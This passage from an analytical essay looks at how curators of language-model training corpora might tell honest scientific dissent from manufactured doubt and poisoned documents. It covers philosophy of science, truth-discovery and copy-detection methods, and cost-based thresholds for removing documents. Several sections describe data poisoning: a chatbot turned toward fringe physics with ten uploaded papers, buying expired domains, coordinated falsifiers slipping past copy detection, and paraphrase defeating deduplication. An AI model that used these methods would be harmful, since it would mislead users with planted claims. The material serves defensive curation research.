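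Zollman illustrated the danger with the bacterial theory of ulcers, which he thought doctors had dropped too quickly after Palmer's study. The literature search by Radomski and colleagues counts against this reading. Rosenstock and colleagues (2017), cited by Weatherall and colleagues, also found in simulations that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard because there are few scientists, the trials are small or the options differ little.

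The model is about which experiments scientists run, so it supports keeping dissent in a corpus only if language models influence that choice. They may well do so. If thousands of researchers ask the same few language models which ideas are worth testing, the researchers could start to behave like the fully connected group, where one run of unlucky results can mislead everyone.

### The tobacco and climate campaigns

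These arguments assume that dissenters are trying to find something out. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes people with a different purpose. In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* told its many readers that cigarettes cause cancer, and a year later the heads of American tobacco companies agreed to counter the scientific evidence with research of their own. In 1954 they hired a respected geneticist, C. C. Little, to run a research committee, which sent a pamphlet of favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. Documents released in lawsuits in the 1990s showed that the companies' own researchers had already linked smoking to disease.

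Oreskes and Conway found some of the same people in later campaigns against climate science, including the physicists Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer. Nash describes the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, in which both men were involved. Its name, report titles and summaries for policymakers closely imitate those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. A classifier that scored documents by style would probably give the two panels' reports similar scores.

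### Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions

Biddle and Leuschner (2015) argue in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* that motive is not what separates such campaigns from ordinary dissent. Scientists often set out to obtain a particular result, and many want fame or money as well as the truth. Research done purely for money or politics is probably harmful, but outsiders can rarely prove that a scientist had no other motive, and some people who deny climate change are sincere.

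Philosophers use the concept of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, to separate honest dissent from manufactured doubt. Evidence is never complete, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A drug company should demand stronger evidence that a medicine is safe than a factory needs before it accepts a batch of belt buckles.

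Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, shows how someone can exploit this choice. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harmful effects, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. Using this strain reduced the chance of a false alarm but increased the chance of missing a real harm.

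According to Biddle and Leuschner, dissent from a hypothesis impedes knowledge if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science. People may fall ill if regulators wrongly dismiss the evidence against bisphenol A.
2. The dissenting research breaks an established standard. An expert panel in toxicology had said that researchers should choose animals that respond to the type of chemical under test.
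3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people, here the manufacturers and the consumers.

The conditions describe who might get hurt, so it is not obvious why research that meets them should hold back knowledge. Biddle and Leuschner answer that powerful groups use such research against scientists, who then waste time on objections they have already answered or become afraid to state strong conclusions. Somebody who used bad methods to attack Einstein's view of simultaneity would be doing poor science, but no industry would promote the work and physicists could ignore it.

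Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the "hockey stick", a graph of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over several centuries that rises steeply in the twentieth. Michael Mann and two colleagues published it in 1998. Two critics, Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, argued that its shape came from bad data and the statistical method. Biddle and Leuschner report that climate scientists soon found serious errors in the criticism, but newspapers and politicians went on using it. In 2005 the chairman of a congressional committee demanded Mann's funding records, computer code and research history.

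The example is less clear-cut than they suggest. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the graph in 2006 and largely supported it. It also found that the statistical method could bias the graph's shape, though this had little effect on the result. A curator who had removed the critics' papers as manufactured doubt would also have removed a partly correct point about statistics.

A larger gap is that the conditions do not cover the invented articles about the blood-pressure drug. These articles break every standard of research, and patients who believed them might stop taking a medicine they need. But a false alarm about a drug hurts its manufacturer, so the articles do not meet the third condition. Biddle and Leuschner claim only that their conditions are sufficient, so this case does not refute their claim, but a filter built on the conditions would let the articles through.

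### Objections and replies

de Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), argue that all the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed. As Miller reports, they make the same objection using real cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that vaccines are safe, threaten the profits of drug companies. Climate denial helps oil producers but hurts companies that sell alternative energy.

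They also object to the condition about standards, because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken one. For example, they may disagree about whether a pattern in the data is a signal or noise. Excluding researchers with a financial interest doesn't help either. In a review of *The Fight against Doubt*, Katherine Furman repeats the book's point that this would also remove mainstream scientists, including a leading defender of vaccines who has investments in the vaccine industry.

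Miller tries to repair the account with three replacement conditions. Dissent is inappropriate if any one of the following is true:

- People produced it, or turned it into policy, through a politically illegitimate process, for instance with massive lobbying.
- Accepting it would distribute the risks of error unjustly, whoever the winners and losers are.
- Its standards of evidence fall outside the range in which a study can tell us anything, or rule out an unwelcome result in advance.

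The last is the easiest to check. Miller's example is an industry researcher who fed ladybirds maize genetically modified to produce a toxin. Almost all were dead after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe. Anyone who compared the two study designs could see the problem without knowing the researcher's motives.

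The condition about justice is much harder to apply, because the two sides may disagree about what the risks are. South African officials who believed that HIV medicines caused AIDS thought they were protecting patients by withholding the medicines. In such cases, Miller would trust the side whose agreement is best explained by knowledge. The signs are that the experts mean the same things by their terms, draw on several kinds of evidence and come from varied backgrounds. That is sensible advice for a government, but a curator who follows it still has to judge the consensus, which was the original difficulty.

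*On epistemically detrimental dissent* offers a simpler proposal with two essential factors: skewed science and effective dissemination to the public. The drug articles would involve both if chatbots began to repeat them. The four papers on the infection would involve neither if the doctors' methods were sound and nobody was promoting their work.

Even a reliable test might do harm if people acted on it. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), de Melo-Martín and Intemann call it "both misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy, whether by masking it, silencing it or discrediting the people behind it. A developer who removed a paper from a corpus would be masking it, and one who attached a note about its funding might be discrediting its authors. They think the real problem is the mistaken belief that good policy requires scientists to agree. Targeting dissent encourages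 that belief, rewards people for manufacturing more doubt, discourages honest critics and weakens the criticism that could expose a consensus bought by industry.

Nash replies that misleading dissent harms even people who have no such belief about policy. Someone deciding whether to support a workplace smoking ban may reasonably want to know how likely it is that second-hand smoke causes cancer. If false reports that experts are divided lead them to put the chance below a third, when the experts put it above 95%, they may oppose a ban they would otherwise support. In 2003 the *South African Medical Journal* announced that it would no longer accept certain articles disputing the science of AIDS. Nash thinks this probably helped readers see where the evidence stood.

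Nash also points out that leaving dissent alone has similar dangers, since it too can reward people for manufacturing doubt, and harassment silences scientists just as rejection does. Neither side has measured which danger is greater, and Nash says more evidence is needed.

### Misleading people with genuine results

Weatherall and colleagues built a version of Zollman's model in which nobody lies. They added policy makers, who run no trials and initially doubt that B is better than A, and a propagandist, who wants the policy makers to keep using A. The propagandist reads every trial but passes on only those in which B did badly. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing.

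A calculation with settings like theirs shows why this works. Twenty scientists each give B to ten patients, and B's true success rate is 55%. By chance, B will fail more often than it succeeds in about five of the twenty trials. A policy maker who listens to ten of the scientists sees, on average, 55 successes and 45 failures, which matches the true rate. The propagandist then adds the five unlucky trials, with about 18 successes and 34 failures. That brings the total to 73 successes and 79 failures, so B looks like the worse treatment.

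In many of the simulations, the scientists became at least 99% sure of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Listening to more scientists and having larger trials both protected the policy makers, since larger trials seldom give the wrong answer by chance. Adding scientists to the field often made the policy makers' beliefs less accurate if they still listened to the same number, because the propagandist had more trials that were wrong by chance to choose from.

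Some of the effect comes from double counting, because the policy maker hears about certain trials from both the scientist and the propagandist. Without the repeats, the totals in the example would be about 64 successes and 62 failures, and B would still look slightly better. But a policy maker who listened to only five scientists would see 41 successes and 48 failures, and would be misled even without the repeats. Removing duplicates from a corpus therefore reduces the effect of selective sharing but does not always eliminate it.

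The propagandist can also pay for trials and publish only the useful ones. Small trials are best for this. With 1,000 patients, a propagandist could run 1,000 trials of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which B failed. Weatherall and colleagues found that selective sharing is still often the better strategy, because it costs less and looks less suspicious. A company can also fund honest scientists whose topics happen to suit it. The tobacco companies' committee supported Wilhelm Hueper because his research convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, which made smoking look less important as a cause.

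Policy makers can be misled even when nobody intends to deceive them. In another simulation, a journalist reported one result for each side in every round. Compared with reporting two results at random, this never improved the policy makers' beliefs, and they often learned the truth much more slowly.

These results complicate Zollman's lesson. A long debate protects scientists from settling on the wrong answer, but when trials are small and the treatments are similarly effective, it also gives the propagandist more time and more results to choose from. The simulations show that selective sharing can work, and Weatherall and colleagues rely on Oreskes and Conway's history for the claim that it mattered in the tobacco case.

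Checking each paper's accuracy and each author's sincerity would not expose selective sharing. The better response is to restore the fifteen trials that the propagandist left out of the example, because deleting the five unlucky ones would also distort the evidence. With those five deleted, B would appear to succeed 62% of the time instead of 55%.

### Fringe science and tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, doubts that written criteria can separate honest dissent from manufactured doubt. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts learn what not to read by spending years with colleagues, and can dismiss a fringe paper without much deliberation. Language models have only the text, and usually give mainstream answers because mainstream science dominates writing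 about technical subjects.

To show how easily that can change, the team set up two custom versions of ChatGPT, one on gravitational waves and one on the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Two physicists chose ten papers for each from viXra, an online archive for work outside the mainstream, which took about ten hours per subject. The team uploaded the papers and told both versions to treat them as authoritative, without comparing them with mainstream work or giving references that led back to viXra. They did not retrain the underlying model, GPT-5.1.

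The physicists then marked the answers out of ten for correctness. The table gives both experts' marks for some of the questions.

| Question | Standard ChatGPT | With ten viXra papers |
|---|---|---|
| Can a deeper law of physics explain the fine-structure constant? | 6 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Is there a closed mathematical expression for it? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7 and 9 | 1 and 0 |
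| What are gravitational waves? | 7 and 9 | 0.5 and 2 |
| Has the LIGO observatory detected them? | 8 and 7 | 2 and 2 |

The average over all six questions on gravitational waves fell from 7.9 to 1.4. The altered answers were fluent, and the non-physicists on the team could not have spotted the errors without help.

The experiment shows that a few documents and some instructions can make a chatbot advocate fringe physics. It is weaker evidence that models cannot recognise fringe work, because the chatbot was instructed to trust the papers. A fairer test would give a model the same papers without instructions and ask which ones a specialist would take seriously. The physicists who chose the papers also wrote the questions and marked the answers.

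Collins and colleagues expect some readers to object that viXra papers may eventually prove right. They accept that what one person calls malign another may call "anticipatory brilliance", but reply that their demonstration works however people define malign. That reply is fair, since they set out to show that someone can manipulate a chatbot unnoticed. The objection is harder for a curator to dismiss, because a curator can learn from tacit knowledge what a community rejects, and in 1984 that might have included the correct theory that bacteria cause ulcers.

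### What a curator could check

Each account suggests something that a person could look up or ask.

| Account | What to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | Does the corpus contain the best case for the rejected view, and the replies to it? | Someone must decide which case is best |
| Longino | Do the dissenters' later papers deal with published criticism? | A new paper has no later papers |
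| Zollman | Is anybody still testing the minority idea? | A false idea can attract tests too |
| Biddle and Leuschner | Do the methods meet the field's written standards, and who pays if the claim is wrong? | Misses falsehoods that hurt producers |
| Miller | Could the study have produced an unwelcome result? | Fabricated data can pass |
| Weatherall and colleagues | Does the mix of results match a trial registry or a systematic review? | Many fields have neither |
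| Collins and colleagues | What do several specialists think after reading the paper? | They may share a mistake |

Nash also suggests checking whether a document reports its sources correctly. In 2013 *The Australian* ran a front-page story headlined "Sea rise 'not linked to warming'", which cited a real study. One of the study's authors said it had found the opposite, and the newspaper withdrew the online version of the story.

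Most of these checks take a person hours, so a curator could use them only on documents that an automatic filter had already flagged. The quickest check on the articles about the blood-pressure drug would be to look for the clinics and trial registrations, which do not exist. The four papers on the infection would probably pass that check, so a specialist would have to read them.

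## Measuring whether sources are independent and reliable

Checking one paper by hand can take hours, and a web corpus holds billions of documents. Truth discovery is a faster method, in which a program estimates which claims are true and which sources are accurate from how the sources agree. It works well when sources make their mistakes independently. When they copy one another, the program also has to determine how many independent sources there are, which is hard without knowing which sources are right.

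### Estimating truth and accuracy together

A program could work out which claims are true if it knew which sources were accurate, and the other way round. Most methods start with a guess and then correct it, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*:

1. Give every source a starting weight, usually the same one.
2. For each question, accept the answer with the most weight behind it.
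3. Recalculate each source's weight from how often it gave the accepted answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers or the weights stop changing.

In an example from the survey, three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of them say Barack Obama was born in Kenya and one says Hawaii, so a majority vote gets the wrong answer. Suppose a program scores the sources on the five politicians for whom there is a majority. The Hawaii source matches the majority on four of the five, while the Kenya sources match it on four and two. The program could then weight each source by the odds that it is right:

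weight = accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

The Hawaii source gets a weight of 4, and the two Kenya sources get 4 and 0.67. Odds from separate sources multiply, so the combined weight is 2.7 for Kenya and 4 for Hawaii. The program switches its answer to Hawaii, and in the next round it gives the Hawaii source even more weight.

Equal starting weights make the first round a majority vote, so the method depends on the majority being right fairly often. But Li and colleagues mention a task in which 62% of the true answers came from only one or two of 18 systems. They suggest setting the starting weights from a few questions with known answers, or from a trusted outside source.

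A majority of sources can be unreliable even on plain matters of fact. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared 2011 data on stock prices from 55 websites and flight times from 38. More than half of the sources gave the correct value in only 70% of cases. Truth-discovery methods found the correct value 96% of the time on average, but none was consistently the best.

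### Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tried the idea on a large part of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion facts from web pages, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". They gave every page a default starting accuracy of 0.8, then alternated between estimating which facts were true and how accurate each page was, to score 119 million pages. Because the extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did, the researchers estimated the two kinds of error separately, so that a page would not lose trust when software misread it.

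The trust scores had almost no relation to PageRank, which Google uses to estimate a page's importance from the links pointing to it. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. The researchers also checked 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. A small research group would benefit from a score that ignores popularity.

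A site would benefit less from this method if it disagreed with the reference database. The researchers tested their results largely against Freebase, a public database of facts. They labelled a fact false if Freebase had a different value for the same property, and left it out if Freebase had none. Versions that also used Freebase to set the starting accuracies did better on this test, but they gave a site that contradicted Freebase a lower starting accuracy even if the site was right.

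Knowledge-Based Trust also did not deal with copying. It noted that some websites copy data from others, and that nobody had yet made copy detection work for billions of sources.

### How copies entrench a mistake

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) illustrates the effect of copying with an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3 and introduced an error while copying.

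| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

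A majority vote gives the wrong employer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. If a program then scores the sources against that result, Sources 3 and 4 get 100% and Source 1 gets 40%. In the next round, the program gives Sources 3 and 4 more weight, accepts the same answers, including the three wrong ones, and stops.

The same thing happens with language models. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested 13 AI agents built on five models with multiple-choice questions. Six of the agents were versions of Llama 3.2, the weakest of the five models on a general-knowledge test. A standard truth-discovery method agreed with the most common answer among those six on 98.8% of the questions, although that answer was right only 47% of the time. The method scored 50.0% overall, compared with 62.4% for a simple majority vote. It beat the majority vote on simulated agents that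 made their mistakes independently, so the shared model caused the failure.

### Shared errors as evidence of copying

Two bookshops that list the correct author for a book may each have looked at the cover. If both list the same wrong author, one has probably copied from the other, because there are many wrong names they could have given. The 2009 method turns this into a calculation. For each pair of sources, the program counts shared true answers, shared false answers and disagreements. With the settings that Dong and colleagues used for bookshops, their formula comes to roughly

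new odds of copying = old odds × 1.2^(shared truths) × 400^(shared errors) × 0.2^(disagreements)

The settings are a 20% error rate for a source's own answers, 100 possible wrong answers per question, and a copier that copies 80% of its data. The starting odds that one source copies the other are 1 to 4. Ten shared true answers with no disagreements raise the odds only to about 1.5 to 1, but adding one shared error raises them to about 600 to 1.

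The program then reduces the votes of probable copiers, decides again which answers are true, and recalculates the odds of copying. It has to apply this reduction from the first round, because otherwise the copiers would win the first vote and all the answers they share would look true. For the employers, this method gets four of the five answers right. It gets all five right when it also estimates each source's accuracy.

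Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookshops, checking author lists for 100 books against the covers. A majority vote was right for 71 books, copy detection for 83, and the full method, which also allowed for similar spellings, for 89. A majority vote among just the ten shops that others had probably copied most was right for only 58, so being copied often is evidently a poor sign of accuracy.

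### Nine websites against three laboratories

Suppose twelve sources answer a yes/no question, whether claim X is true, and each is right 80% of the time. Nine websites say X is true and three laboratories say it is false. If X was as likely as not beforehand, and all twelve are independent, each source has a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so

odds for X = 4⁹ ÷ 4³ = 4,096 to 1

Now suppose eight of the websites copied the ninth. They add no evidence, so only one website counts:

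odds for X = 4 ÷ 4³ = 1 to 16

X looked nearly certain before, but the odds are now 16 to 1 against it. The 2009 formula gives copiers slightly more weight, because a copier may check some of what it copies. Under that formula, the nine websites count as about 1.25 sources, and the odds against X are about 11 to 1.

The laboratories need the same check. If all three laboratories tested samples from the same contaminated batch, they also count as a single source, and the odds are even.

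Dependence is often partial. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters that n partly dependent ones are worth, judged by how much their share of the vote varies:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]

At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten independent ones. The two thousand invented articles about the blood-pressure drug would also count as about ten, or as one if they were perfectly correlated. The formula applies to a consensus too. Thousands of gastroenterologists learned about ulcers from the same few textbooks, so they counted as far fewer independent opinions. Measuring independence can therefore help dissenters as well as expose poisoned data.

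A careful attacker can avoid detection. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, Dong and colleagues added falsifiers who all gave the same false answer to one question. A thousand falsifiers failed to get it accepted when they copied all their other answers exactly from one another. Four were enough when the source they copied was right about everything else and they changed a fifth of what they copied. Falsifying five answers this way took more than 700 falsifiers, so the method protects least against an attacker who wants to plant only one claim.

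### When honest dissenters look like copiers

Detecting copying through shared errors requires knowing which claims are errors. If the program's current estimate of the truth is wrong, honest dissenters who independently reached the right answer will appear to share errors.

Two laboratories that have never been in contact might agree on three yes/no questions, each time against the accepted answer. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 4.2 instead of 400. (The original method assumes at least two wrong answers, so this example stretches it a little.) Three shared errors would raise the odds from 1:4 to about 18:1, or a 95% chance of copying. Two websites that did copy three accepted answers would get only a 30% chance. The program would therefore discount the honest laboratories but barely discount the websites that copied.

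Berti-Equille, who co-developed the 2009 method, showed that looking for shared errors can fail when the sources that share them are the majority. The experiment added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to school science questions. Once these agents were the majority, the shared-error method treated their answers as correct and so found no errors in common. Its accuracy was about 46%, while discounting agents that shared an underlying model kept accuracy at about 86%. When the added agents hid their common origin, discounting agents that often agreed, whether right or wrong, gave about 72%.

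Those two alternatives avoid the circularity, but they also penalise sources that agree because they are right. Berti-Equille tried many random selections of agents on the general-knowledge test. Discounting agents that shared a model beat a majority vote in 98% of the selections where the largest group was not the most accurate, but did worse than the vote in 84% of those where it was. Berti-Equille also tested two statistics for distinguishing these cases without known answers, but neither did much better than chance when the results of all four tests were combined.

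Twenty questions with known answers were more useful than any method of combining agents because they were enough to identify the best agent. Nobody has such answers in an unresolved scientific dispute, so this problem, like the one in the subpopulation theorem, requires information from outside the data.

Asking several language models to judge a disputed paper does not provide that information either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

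### Timing, citations, data and methods

Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) argued in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* that trying to make the web consistent would be a fallacy, since people must be able to express dissent, and that the important thing is to determine which sources depend on others. Some evidence of dependence can be found without knowing which sources are right.

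Timing can reveal that one source is copying another. If a website repeatedly makes the same changes as another a day later, it is probably copying, whether the changes are corrections or mistakes. The survey by Li and colleagues describes one method that infers copying from such histories and another that uses records of who follows and reposts whom on Twitter. Citations can reveal similar dependence among scientific papers. Ten articles that all cite one experiment for a claim count as one piece of evidence, however many authors they have.

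Sources that report original data are more likely to be independent, because a source that only copies has no data of its own. Different methods are even stronger evidence of independence, since they are unlikely to fail in the same way. For example, the evidence that continents move includes fossils, magnetic stripes on the sea floor and satellite measurements, and no single faulty instrument could have produced all three.

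Language models can now collect much of this information. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) studied the long dispute over why some materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. They used a model to read highly cited papers from 1950 to 2025 and score, from 0 to 5, how strongly each paper supported each of nine explanations. The model also recorded the type of evidence, including 22 kinds of experiment, and the researchers linked the papers by date and citation. Of nearly 18,000 papers, 5,446 took some position.

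With such a map, a curator could see whether support for a minority explanation comes from several kinds of experiment or from one group that cites itself. Cheng and colleagues did not use their map this way, and they warn that having few papers does not make an explanation incorrect. They also kept only the most-cited 10% of papers from each year, which probably excludes much dissent. A curator would have to add the less-cited papers back.

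Independence does not settle everything, since somebody can still mislead readers by passing on only the convenient results of independent and honest laboratories.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

A poll can sometimes reveal that the minority is right if it also asks people to predict how others will answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people for both their own answer and this prediction, then chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted.

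They illustrate it with the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes given that it is not. People know these two figures but not which case is real, and at first they consider both equally likely. The rest follows from Bayes' rule:

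- Someone inclined to say yes puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60%, and so predicts that 78% of people will say yes.
- Someone inclined to say no puts it at 20%, and predicts 66%.
- With 60% of people in the first group and 40% in the second, the average prediction is 73%.

Only 60% say yes. The other 40% say no, more than the 27% people expected, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

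The rule works because people who know about Harrisburg also know that most others will get the question wrong, while the majority don't realize they are missing anything. Scientific dissenters are often in a similar position, because they know both the standard view and the argument against it, while many of their colleagues know only the standard view.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

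The rule is guaranteed to work only with a large group of people who answer honestly, reason consistently and know roughly how opinion would divide in each case. Even then, it gives only the best answer given the evidence people have. If everyone's evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer can be wrong. For example, a poll of gastroenterologists in 1975 could not have uncovered evidence that Marshall and Warren had not yet collected.

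A training corpus rarely contains the predictions that the rule needs, because authors seldom estimate what percentage of their colleagues would agree with them. A phrase such as "contrary to the prevailing view" is a rough prediction, but cranks use it as readily as careful dissenters, and a poisoner can add it to every article. The rule is more promising for surveys of scientists. The network that asked thousands of scientists about the cause of COVID-19 could also have asked them how many others would agree.

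Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the rule to language models. They estimated the models' predictions from how often their answers coincided over many questions, rather than asking for them. In a simulation with four models and two possible answers, the rule was right 79.9% of the time and a majority vote 85.1%. An inverted version, which uses the predictions that would go with the answers a model did not give, was right 90.5% of the time. Ai and colleagues think the original rule did worse because models lack the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people. But agreement between models is a weak substitute for a person's knowledge of what others believe, so the simulation does not fully test the rule.

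The inverted version did worse than a majority vote when Berti-Equille tested it on questions designed around popular misconceptions, scoring 52.6% against 65.0%. Of the four tests, this one is the closest to a case where the majority is wrong.

*Beyond Majority Voting* deals with answering questions, while *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a related scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, to train models not to flatter users. The latter paper notes that the method no longer separates honest from dishonest answers when people already know how opinion divides, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. Both conditions are common in disputes with a well-known consensus.

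### Domain dates, duplicates, retractions and trial registrations

A developer usually has some records about a document besides its text, and most of them do not depend on whether the document's claims are true. A website registered last month that already has four hundred medical articles deserves a closer look. An old website is not necessarily more trustworthy, because its address may have been sold to a new owner. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large training collections for $60, by buying expired addresses that the collections still pointed to.

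Bursts of similar pages are another warning sign. If two hundred pages about a rarely discussed drug appear within a week, they may come from one author. They may also be honest reports of a regulator's safety warning, so a developer would need to check whether the pages were prompted by a real event.

Bursts are harder to find when a language model paraphrases the copies. Deduplication programs commonly compare short sequences of words and treat two pages as near-copies if they have about 75% or 80% of their sequences in common. If a language model changes one word in five at random, only 33% of the original five-word sequences remain, and the two pages have about 20% of their sequences in common. Programs that compare meaning can still match the pages, but they would also group honest papers that argue for the same claim, including the four on the infection.

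Detecting machine-written text does not show which sources are unreliable, because honest scientists use language models too. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated in *Delving into LLM-Assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications through Excess Vocabulary* (2025) that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 were processed with a language model. Asking a model to judge a document's reliability has also helped little so far. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of the pages it had retrieved and then answered again, and its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

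The record of who handled a scientific paper can be more informative than its text. Reese Richardson and colleagues reported in 2025 that 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* had handled about 1.3% of its papers but about 30% of those it later retracted. This justifies checking the other papers those editors accepted, though it does not show that any particular one is false.

Crossref, which manages identifiers for scholarly articles, made the Retraction Watch database public in 2023, making it easier for developers to check papers for retractions automatically. The check fails if a copy of a paper has lost its identifier, or if a language model has restated the retracted finding without citing the paper.

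Trial registration is the most specific of these signals. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before it begins, and the public entry lists the treatment, the planned number of patients and usually the hospitals. A program can look up the registration number in an article and compare the details. This would catch invented trials that have no number, and many that borrow one from a real trial of something else. A forger could still register a trial that never takes place, because registry staff do not visit the clinics. The check also cannot assess laboratory work or case reports, which need no registration, or older research. A filter that required a registration number would remove Marshall and Warren's 1984 paper, which has none.

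## Choosing whether to remove, down-weight or label a document

Records such as trial registrations and domain dates can raise or lower the suspicion that a document is poison, but they seldom prove it either way. A developer therefore has to act on a probability, and the best action depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The removal rule

Let q be the probability that a document is poison, given everything the developer knows about it. A is the cost of admitting a poisoned document to the corpus, and R is the cost of wrongly removing a legitimate one. Keeping the document has an expected cost of q × A, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × R. Removal is cheaper when the first figure is larger than the second, which rearranges to

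q > R ÷ (A + R)

If admitting a poisoned document is as bad as wrongly removing a legitimate one, the developer should remove any document that is more likely than not to be poison. If admitting poison is nine times as bad as wrongful removal, the developer should remove any document with more than a 10% chance of being poison. That threshold rises to 90% if wrongful removal is nine times as bad.

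A filter that seems accurate can fall well short of such thresholds. Suppose a corpus contains one million documents that contradict the standard view in their fields, and 1% of them are poison. A filter catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Poison | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

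Only 15.4% of the flagged documents are poison, because legitimate documents outnumbered poison 99 to 1 before filtering. Deleting everything the filter flags makes sense only if admitting a poisoned document does more than 5.5 times as much harm as losing a legitimate one.

If 2% of the wrongly flagged documents later prove right, the filter will have deleted 990 correct documents, or one for every nine poisoned documents it caught. The 2% is a guess, since nobody knows how often dissent proves right. The other 48,510 wrongly flagged documents also have some value, for the reasons Mill gave.

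Catching all 10,000 poisoned documents would raise their share of the flagged documents only from 15.4% to 16.8%. Cutting the filter's false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise that share to 64.5%.

A developer can also apply the filter selectively. The filter in the example flags poison 18 times as often as it flags legitimate text, so a flag multiplies the odds that a document is poison by 18. For a typical document, the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%. If a page comes from a sudden burst of anonymous articles, half of which are poison, its odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1, a probability of about 95%. A flag could therefore justify deleting that page, but it would justify only a closer look at a lone paper.

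### How the costs vary by field and over time

The harm from admitting a poisoned document depends on what people might do if they believed it. Patients may stop taking a medicine because of an invented side effect, but a false theory of gravity rarely hurts anyone. The harm from wrongly removing a document depends on how unsettled the question is and how much other text supports the same view. Removing a paper matters little if it is one of five thousand that support a view, but it matters more if it is one of only four written by a small group of dissenters.

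The costs in this table are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how far the threshold can move.

| Document | A | R | Remove if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous page on the side effects of a common drug | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Paper proposing an unorthodox theory of gravity | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| One of four papers attributing a disease to infection | 20 | 60 | 75% |

At a 15.4% chance of being poison, the first document should be removed and the other two kept. Medicine is difficult because keeping poison and removing valid dissent can both do serious harm. False medical claims injure people, but trials have also overturned many established practices, so a document that contradicts current practice may be right.

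A and R also change over time. Early in an epidemic, people act at once on what they read and researchers have settled very little, so both are high. R usually falls once good tests have refuted a claim. Removing Peter Duesberg's papers on AIDS would do much less harm today than in 1988, when it would have hidden an unresolved objection. A developer who never revisits a threshold will be applying outdated values of A and R to new disputes.

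Developers may also estimate A and R from complaints, which would put A too high relative to R. Someone harmed by a chatbot's false medical advice can complain or sue. If a discovery comes late because a model never mentioned the idea, the people it would have helped don't know that they lost anything, so they don't complain.

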